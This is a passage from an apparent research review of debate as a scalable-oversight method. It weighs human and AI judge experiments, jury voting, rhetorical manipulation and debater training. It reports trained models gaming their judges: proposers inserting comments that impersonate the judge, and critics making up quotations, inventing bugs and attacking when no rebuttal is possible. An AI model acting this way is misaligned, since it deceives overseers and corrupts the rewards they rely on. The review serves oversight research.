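**The gain is probably smaller than 16 points.** Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before starting a discussion. Until then, their procedure was the same as for the 92 people in the main debate condition. One improved by 11 points and the other by only 4. Combining all three groups, 324 people in total, gives a rise from about 48.5% to 58.6%, or 10 points.

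The final accuracy of 57.6% is also low. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so the result is not clearly better than guessing. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. Confident answers were correct more often. In the debate and group-discussion conditions together, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75.

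**Whether debate helps people answer related questions is uncertain.** Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, they might read about American policy on supersonic flights and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the people who answered the question they had read about.

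Carro and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the benefit transferred. However, the 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups ran from −15 to +13 points. The result is too imprecise to distinguish full transfer from none.

### Voting, discussion and juries

A single judge may be careless or unusually prejudiced, so one remedy is to use several. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

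These are the best results in the study, but most of the improvement seems to come from arithmetic. If each person is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability:

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

When *p* is near 50%, this formula multiplies any change in individual accuracy by about 1.5. Among the 216 people, 19.9% changed from wrong to right and 6.9% from right to wrong, a gain of 13 points. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 19.5 points, almost exactly the 19.4-point gain with voting, so voting amplified the improvement from the debate. Weighting votes by confidence added two correct groups out of 72, both before and after the debate.

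Discussion made people more confident but not significantly more accurate. In one condition, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose by an insignificant 2.9 points, and confidence rose again.

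According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) showed that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. The paper argued that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

The voting formula shows why diversity matters. If each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%, so adding jurors makes a mistake more likely. A debater trained to win would look for claims where most people's intuition is wrong, so a jury that does well on average could still fail on the claims it faces. Voudouris and colleagues stress this worst case, whereas the debaters in the experiment only defended statements the researchers gave them.

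### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The table shows some of the results when the researchers had not told the models what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
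| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker AI models, which don't. But except for Gemma, these models were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debate. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debate could add little.

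To give the models more to learn, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. This lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but did not raise it for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a model that didn't improve may have been putting the instruction to hold its belief first.

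Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as their human judges. When the researchers told it to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs, and the debaters knew this description, it was right 78.5% of the time.

Panels of AI judges show how a jury can go wrong when its members are too similar. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debates. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, with different personas, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these mixed panels' accuracy from 58%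 to 64%. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so either could explain the improvement. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

An opponent can protect a judge from a false argument only if the judge responds to the substance of what each side says. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could give one side an advantage, using four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges read the debate but not the story.

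The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** placing information so that the judge's first impression carries too much weight.
- **Verbosity:** making the argument longer.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal language that adds nothing.

They did this for the side accusing the culprit in some debates and for the other side in the rest. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was.

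On average, the manipulation techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If readers would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would have chosen the side that used the techniques. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that the techniques worked as a group, but not which of them worked.

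Liu and colleagues also tested each debate on six AI models before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure therefore probably overstates the effect of ordinary jargon or padding. It may be a better estimate of what would happen in training, because training also keeps whatever sways the judge.

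The researchers left the other side's text unchanged, which is a more important limitation for debate. In every debate, the opponent's rebuttal answered the original argument, so it couldn't point out a fallacy or a meaningless technical term in the new one. The results show that judges can't be relied on to discount rhetoric by themselves, but they don't show how judges would react if a critic exposed it.

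Some indirect evidence suggests that exposing the manipulation would help. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked participants to identify that side only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the manipulation. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the culprit may have been easier to identify in the first pair.

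Kobi Hackenburg's research suggests that the amount of text an AI produces affects how persuasive it is. In *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, an account for Falling Walls, Hackenburg describes comparing AI with professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive than either group, and about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. Its advantage came from supplying more factual information faster than any person could, and disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and limited it to messages of human length.

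In those conversations, nobody argued against the AI. In a debate, the other side can supply facts just as quickly, so speed alone shouldn't favour the false answer. The finding is still a reason to keep the word limits that most debate experiments use.

### Which conditions separate gains from null results

The table compares the final accuracy of human judges across experiments. The "comparison" column shows accuracy under consultancy, except in the first row, where judges had the story and quotations without arguments.

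| Experiment | What judges could rely on | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds, 60% threshold | The whole story, for up to five minutes | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Verified quotations | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 78% | 88% |
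| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unverified arguments | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate helped when the debaters knew facts the judge lacked and couldn't look up, and argued well enough to bring them out. It made no difference when judges could read the story for themselves or when the debater was GPT-4 in 2023. Debate seems to help even without verified quotations, but accuracy was much higher with them. Some of that difference may come from the judges, since Khan and colleagues selected and trained theirs, whereas each person in Carro and colleagues' experiment read a single debate.

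In the four experiments where debate did better than consultancy, its advantage was 9 or 10 points. That is surprisingly consistent for such different subjects and judges. It may partly be because the consultant in all four experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

All these questions were about facts, and none required the judge to follow a long chain of reasoning in which every step was visible but hard to check. OpenAI's physics puzzles in 2019 came closer, but Barnes and colleagues published no success rates. There is therefore little human evidence about the situations where obfuscated arguments would arise.

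None of the experiments isolates the effect of a claim going unchallenged. The closest is the two-round experiment by Parrish and colleagues, which measured accuracy before and after counter-arguments and found almost no change. But every argument in it received a counter-argument, so judges never had to interpret a critic's silence. Comparisons of debate with consultancy don't isolate the effect either, because several things change at once when the judge hears a second case, sees more evidence and reads replies to some claims but not others.

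A direct test would use debates in which the critic could attack any of several claims and left some unchallenged. Researchers could ask judges how likely each claim was to be true, and compare their answers for the unchallenged claims with how often those claims were true. They could also tell some judges that the critic catches most errors and others that it misses most. A judge who reasons well should rely on the critic's silence far more in the first case, but nobody has yet measured whether people do.

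## Evidence from AI judges: checking a challenge or merely repeating it

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to AI models to compare six protocols on nine tasks.

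When a weaker model's verdicts supply the reward in training, that model is the actual judge, not a stand-in for a human one, so its errors matter even if people wouldn't make them.

### What an AI judge can stand in for

Rahman and colleagues had AI judges assess the same COVID-19 claims as their human judges. After a debate, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both matched the human judges' accuracy of about 70%. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) replaced one of the people scoring debate speeches with an AI model. Some models agreed with the remaining people as well as people agreed with each other, and larger models generally agreed more than smaller ones.

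Equally accurate judges can still disagree on many claims. If two judges each assess 70% of true-or-false claims correctly and their errors are independent, they give the same verdict on only 58% of claims. Judges that are equally accurate on one set of questions may also differ in accuracy on another. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) warns that an AI judge may not reproduce human judgement on subjective questions, where the judge's prior beliefs matter a lot.

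So an AI judge can show whether a protocol helps *some* judge weaker than the debaters, but not which false arguments would fool a person. Debaters trained against a human judge would find those arguments.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues studied whether debate still helps when the judge has the same material as the debaters but is less capable. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each other, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

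When the debaters could quote an article hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering unaided. Every judge did better still when it read the article itself.

The gains mostly disappeared on text questions about subjects such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the models' training had prepared them to answer questions directly but not to judge arguments. These models are now old, so the results are more useful as a warning about hidden-text experiments than as a guide to current judges.

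Another of their findings has held up better. In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected more right ones. The rules may have caused some of the additional rejections of right answers, because they made the opponent object to every answer.

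### Letting the critic agree

Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement, so their critic could agree with the proposer. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge, who could see everything, decided whether the proposer's answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy.

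In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro played both debaters and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. On their own, they solved 62.5% and 12.5% of the puzzles. The proposer gave 75 right answers and 45 wrong ones in each condition, though not always on the same puzzles, and the judge sorted them as follows:

| Condition | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
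| Consultancy | 74 | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Debate | 75 | 0 | 10 | 35 |

A judge has relied too much on the proposer if it accepts a wrong answer, and too much on an objection or its own faulty check if it rejects a right one. In training, accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. For someone who wants to use the answers, the most important figure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which was 22 of 96 (23%) under consultancy and 10 of 85 (12%) under debate.

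Accuracy doesn't separate these errors. A judge who accepted every answer would be right 62.5% of the time without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores. If the judge sorts *c* answers of one kind correctly and makes *e* errors in total, its score for that kind is:

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *e*)

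Under consultancy, the judge's F1 score is 0.87 (148/171) for right answers and 0.67 (46/69) for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.77. Under debate, the scores are 0.94 and 0.88, for a macro-F1 of 0.91. A judge who accepted every answer would score 0.77 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.38.

A one-sided defence does help the judge avoid rejecting correct answers. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the answer, it rejected a correct one on 10.8% of the puzzles, and adding the proposer's explanation cut this to 0.8%. But the explanation also raised wrong acceptances from 13.3% to 18.3%, so it seems to have made the judge more trusting in general.

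### Testing a claim or taking it as testimony

Debate improved macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, although one of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the groups:

1. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
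2. The judge tested the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony to summarise.

The critic's scores in the table come from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report. The "judge checked" columns show how often a judge that reached a correct verdict did its own work, such as tracing the code.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the answer alone | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Gain from debate |
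|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.72 | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

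In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that difference can't explain why debate helped in only three.

Two transcripts show the difference between a judge testing a debater's claim and taking it on trust. One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. After the critic pointed this out, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked out the minimum itself, built a three-node test case that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

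In the other transcript, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program has no such special case and prints 4. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Checking can also go wrong. In a third debate, both sides correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug that the program's previous line ruled out. The prompt included instructions to verify everything independently and distrust the proposer's defence, which Elasky and colleagues suspected encouraged such inventions. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed its debate score. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore fell to 7 points, which is probably the better estimate for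 this pairing.

The two conditions are only a hypothesis, because they are based on five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the data which one matters, or whether a general difference in ability explains both. The evidence about checking also comes from a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, whose labels no person has checked. I doubt reviewer error explains a fall from 82% to 31%, but the smaller differences may mean little.

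### Signs that judges still follow the critic

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) are more doubtful that judges check the critic's claims. They think much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's better judgement, and that the judge probably accepts it without checking.

Both judges classified answers less accurately when the critic was wrong. The recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge, a measure of how many answers it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.56. So Qwen3.5-35B, which seemed to check nearly everything, followed a wrong critic at least as readily as gpt-oss-20B, which seemed to check little. The comparison between right and wrong critics isn't clean, because critics tend to be wrong about harder questions, which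 the judge would also find harder.

The Gemini results fit the same pattern. The critic agreed with 10 wrong answers and objected to one right answer. The judge accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected no right ones.

Both accounts could be true. A judge may carefully trace and confirm the critic's counterexample, yet accept everything the critic leaves unchallenged without looking for flaws the critic missed. In at least 89% of their wrong acceptances on the puzzles, the judges adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it. A cleaner experiment would plant false objections to answers that the judge can assess correctly by itself, and count how often it changes its verdict.

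### What the critics missed and invented

How much a judge can infer from a critic's silence depends on how often critics challenge wrong answers and how often they challenge right ones. These experiments also provide both rates, at least for whole answers. Based on the error rates in Elasky and colleagues, critics challenged 47% to 78% of wrong answers and 1% to 16% of right ones.

The Gemini critic was among the most informative. Of the answers it agreed with, 88% were right, compared with 62.5% of all the answers it reviewed. Like the Gemini critic, the Claude Opus 4.6 critic almost never objected to a right answer, but it missed about half of the wrong ones, so only 74% of the answers it agreed with were right, compared with 61% overall. These critics were untrained, and the prompt for the programming problems told both sides that they could win together.

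Invented objections were rare on the puzzles, at 0.8% to 1.7% of all answers, and more common on code, at 3.0% to 10.7%. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think objections are easier to invent for code because a false trace looks plausible to a judge who can't run the program. A false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

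### One objection was enough

The judges gained almost nothing from the debate after the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and that statement scored about the same as those who also read the rebuttals, and reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. In the Gemini pairing, the full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle and the shorter version $0.13. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

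Extra text doesn't explain the gain, which seems to come from the independent objection. On code, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. This didn't significantly help the Qwen3.5-35B judge, and it lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.64.

The null result for rebuttals comes from untrained debaters making a couple of free-form speeches, so it tells us little about protocols that use recursion. It does suggest that simply making debates between models longer won't help.

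A reader of the June post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version isn't adversarial. The reader also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards judges who don't agree with everything. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had also risen in the three successful pairings, by 8 to 11 points. That seems to answer the second objection, but the first still applies, because these critics had no reason to attack an answer they judged correct.

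The update adds three pairings on mathematics and reports that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings overall. Consultancy is a weak baseline for mathematics, though. With the gpt-oss models, a judge who saw only the answer scored 0.75. The proposer's defence lowered the score to 0.68 in consultancy, and adding the critic in debate only brought it back to 0.75. Debate beat the answer-only judge by about five points or more in four of the eight pairings.

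### Stronger judges and stronger debaters

Debate also helps less as the judge improves. When Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as large as the debaters, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the debate score stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. Together with the two failed pairings, this suggests that debate helps most when the judge is clearly weaker than the critic but can still test what the critic points out.

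*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the same relationship across 13 models. The study gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one as a judge and one as a debater. It compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge as debaters. This is encouraging because improving the judge helps, and more capable debaters don't cancel the benefit. Engels and colleagues say the flat debater rating is expected in an adversarial game. A more capable model strengthens both the false case and the true one.

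They also estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 Elo points ahead of the overseer, a gap at which Arena users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11. Debate scored 51.7%, which means the judge is close to guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Three other oversight games, such as spotting deliberately hidden faults in code, scored between 9% and 14%, but random play almost never wins those games, so debate's higher score is not clear evidence that it works better. The debate estimate is also an extrapolation, since the models' ratings spanned only 274 points.

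### Whether the critic has to oppose

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) lets either side adopt the other's answer, which goes further than letting the critic agree. The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the models they judged.

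| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Debate with fixed positions did no better than picking one of the two contested answers at random, and did worse than showing the judge two separate cases. This is the best evidence for collaboration. When a judge is too weak to follow a dispute between experts, forcing one expert to keep defending a mistake only makes the mistake more convincing. If both experts are competent and honest, the one who is wrong can often recognise a good argument that the judge would miss.

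However, the judge contributed almost nothing to the collaborative result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of those 607 cases. More than a third of those shared answers were wrong. The researchers call this an agreement trap. On average, the judge would have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger model's answer, if it could have identified that model.

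Fixed opposition is most useful when the models can't be trusted. A critic required to oppose will at least look for a flaw in an answer that both models would otherwise try to get the judge to accept. The collaborative protocol assumes that both models follow instructions and reason reliably, though the researchers say that debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models. Debate also did better relative to collaboration when the judge was more capable. For the GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 pairing, collaboration was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judge and about 3 points behind with stronger ones.

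Letting the critic agree without requiring the two sides to reach a consensus partly avoids both problems. The critic doesn't have to object to correct answers, and any disagreement remains visible. But a critic who is free to agree needs a reason to keep looking for flaws, and these experiments relied on prompts to provide one.

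## Whether challenges stay informative under training

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that had been prompted to look for errors. Debate training instead rewards critics for winning the judge's verdict. The reward is the same whether the critic exposes a real error or talks the judge out of a correct answer, so training could make critics better at finding flaws, better at judge hacking, or both.

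Training may affect the proposer and the critic differently. A developer who keeps only the trained proposer needs its answers to be accurate, while someone who reads the debate needs objections that still help tell right answers from wrong ones.

### An early result with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to find that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. The researchers trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to argue about short stories, from which the judge saw only quotations. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier experiments.

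Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge raised its win rate from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants mostly repeated their earlier quotations.

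The debaters' replies may have contributed little to this. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, where neither side sees the other's case. One-round debates, which had no replies, worked as well as two-round ones. The researchers suggest that an opponent helps during training because unsupported claims look weak next to a case full of evidence. This effect requires evidence the judge can trust, such as verified quotations.

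### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, published in August 2026, used competition-style problems. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could see everything and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

They compared four ways of training the proposer:

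- **Judge alone:** the judge reads the proposer's solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Debate:** the judge also reads a critique.
- **Debate with a rebuttal:** the proposer replies to the critique before the judge decides.
- **True answers:** a program compares the final answer with the correct one, which shows roughly what training could achieve with perfect rewards.

In the first three, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

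They measured how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN the number it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

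For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of all answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 72% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 693 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 96% | 0.22 |
| Fooled by the critic | 70 of 700 | 12 of 300 | 8% | 0.10 |

When the proposer fools the judge, its reward rises from 72% to 96% even though no more of its answers are right. The MCC falls whichever side fools the judge, and Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of judge hacking. But the MCC could also fall without judge hacking, because a better proposer may make fewer but subtler mistakes, which are harder for the judge to catch. Looking at the MCC together with the proposer's accuracy is therefore safer.

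### What debate preserved

With the judge alone, the proposer's reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily and accuracy peaked, then declined. The proposer had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

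With debate, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. On problems held back from training, peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between the judge alone and true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is a large share of a small gap, and it is imprecise. At the 95% lower bound for debate's peak accuracy, 73.7%, the recovered share would fall to about 23% if the other two figures stayed the same. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

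They consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak, which seems right because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

Two attempts to help the judge without a critic failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions sped up judge hacking, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered the peak and steepened the decline.

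### Why critics won by length, and what a word limit costs

These results depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without the limit, critics won by writing longer critiques, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic can fit its attack to the solution it has read, while the proposer has to write a solution that withstands any attack. The judge's preference for long answers gave the critic an easy way to use this advantage. Once the critic wins nearly every time, right and wrong answers earn the proposer almost the same reward, so it has little to learn from.

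The limit applies only to what the judge reads. The critic can reason privately at any length, so the limit doesn't prevent it from finding a subtle error, though it may leave too little room to explain the error to the judge.

Even with a word limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They were more aggressive at 150 words than at lower limits, and sometimes dominated the debate.

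Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. In the formula for unchallenged claims, *d* and *f* were both approaching 1, so the judge could learn only from an objection's content. That content still seems to have been useful to this judge. Kenton and colleagues found that critics won mostly by pointing to steps that the proposer really had skipped or not justified. Critics also quibbled about the wording of the problem, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes.

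That changed when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mainly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it.

Adding a rebuttal brought the weaker judge back to discussing the mathematics, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge. So rebuttals seem most valuable when the judge can't check an objection itself, although the proposer's rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations.

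Even a critic trained with the true answers may struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

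### When answers improve but challenges get worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (July 2026), who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to make harsh and baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer debates, the critic first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

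Accuracy rose even though the verdicts got worse. In the last row of the table above, the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. It wrongly rejects 90% of right answers, but the proposer is still two and a half times as likely to win with a right answer as with a wrong one. Training can use that difference over thousands of debates to improve accuracy, though a person reading one debate would learn very little from the verdict.

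The two teams emphasise different causes. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects the solution, don't penalise it for false objections and give it the last word. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of the problems and assess most of the solutions before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which made the experiment less realistic.

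The rules are probably at least part of the explanation. Kenton and colleagues used the same one-sided reward and also let the critic speak last in the basic version. Their critics hacked the judge until the team imposed a word limit. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the problem developed more slowly when the judge was stronger. Neither team tried the other's models and problems, so their results can't show how much each difference matters.

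Kenton and colleagues tolerate a dishonest critic because they use only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty, and say that debate can work correctly even if the critic lies. This makes sense if the only aim is a better proposer, but a critic trained this way would be a poor adviser to someone deciding whether an answer is right.

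### Whether the critic needs training at all

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training, because training runs are expensive. In this method, a model writes many answers, and the researchers keep those the judge scores highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, which covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. It also wrote 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model, acting as judge, estimated the chance that each solution was right.

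Suppose a procedure draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. It picks the solution ranked *r*, counting up from the worst, with probability:

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With ten draws from a pool of 50, best-of-*n* selection picks the top solution 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. Increasing *n* selects more strongly for proposer solutions that the judge scores highly. The researchers could apply separate selection to the critic by choosing the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most.

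On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that a judge without a critic scored highest raised their scores but made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no significant difference overall. In a follow-up analysis posted under the study, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than choosing the harshest.

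One of the programming examples shows the kind of critique that selection can reward. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. The proposer guessed a formula, which gives 6 for a tree with a centre and two endpoints. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case. In a stronger critique, the critic said the correct answer was 4. The judge estimated the probability that the solution was right at 0.59 after the weak critique and zero after the stronger one.

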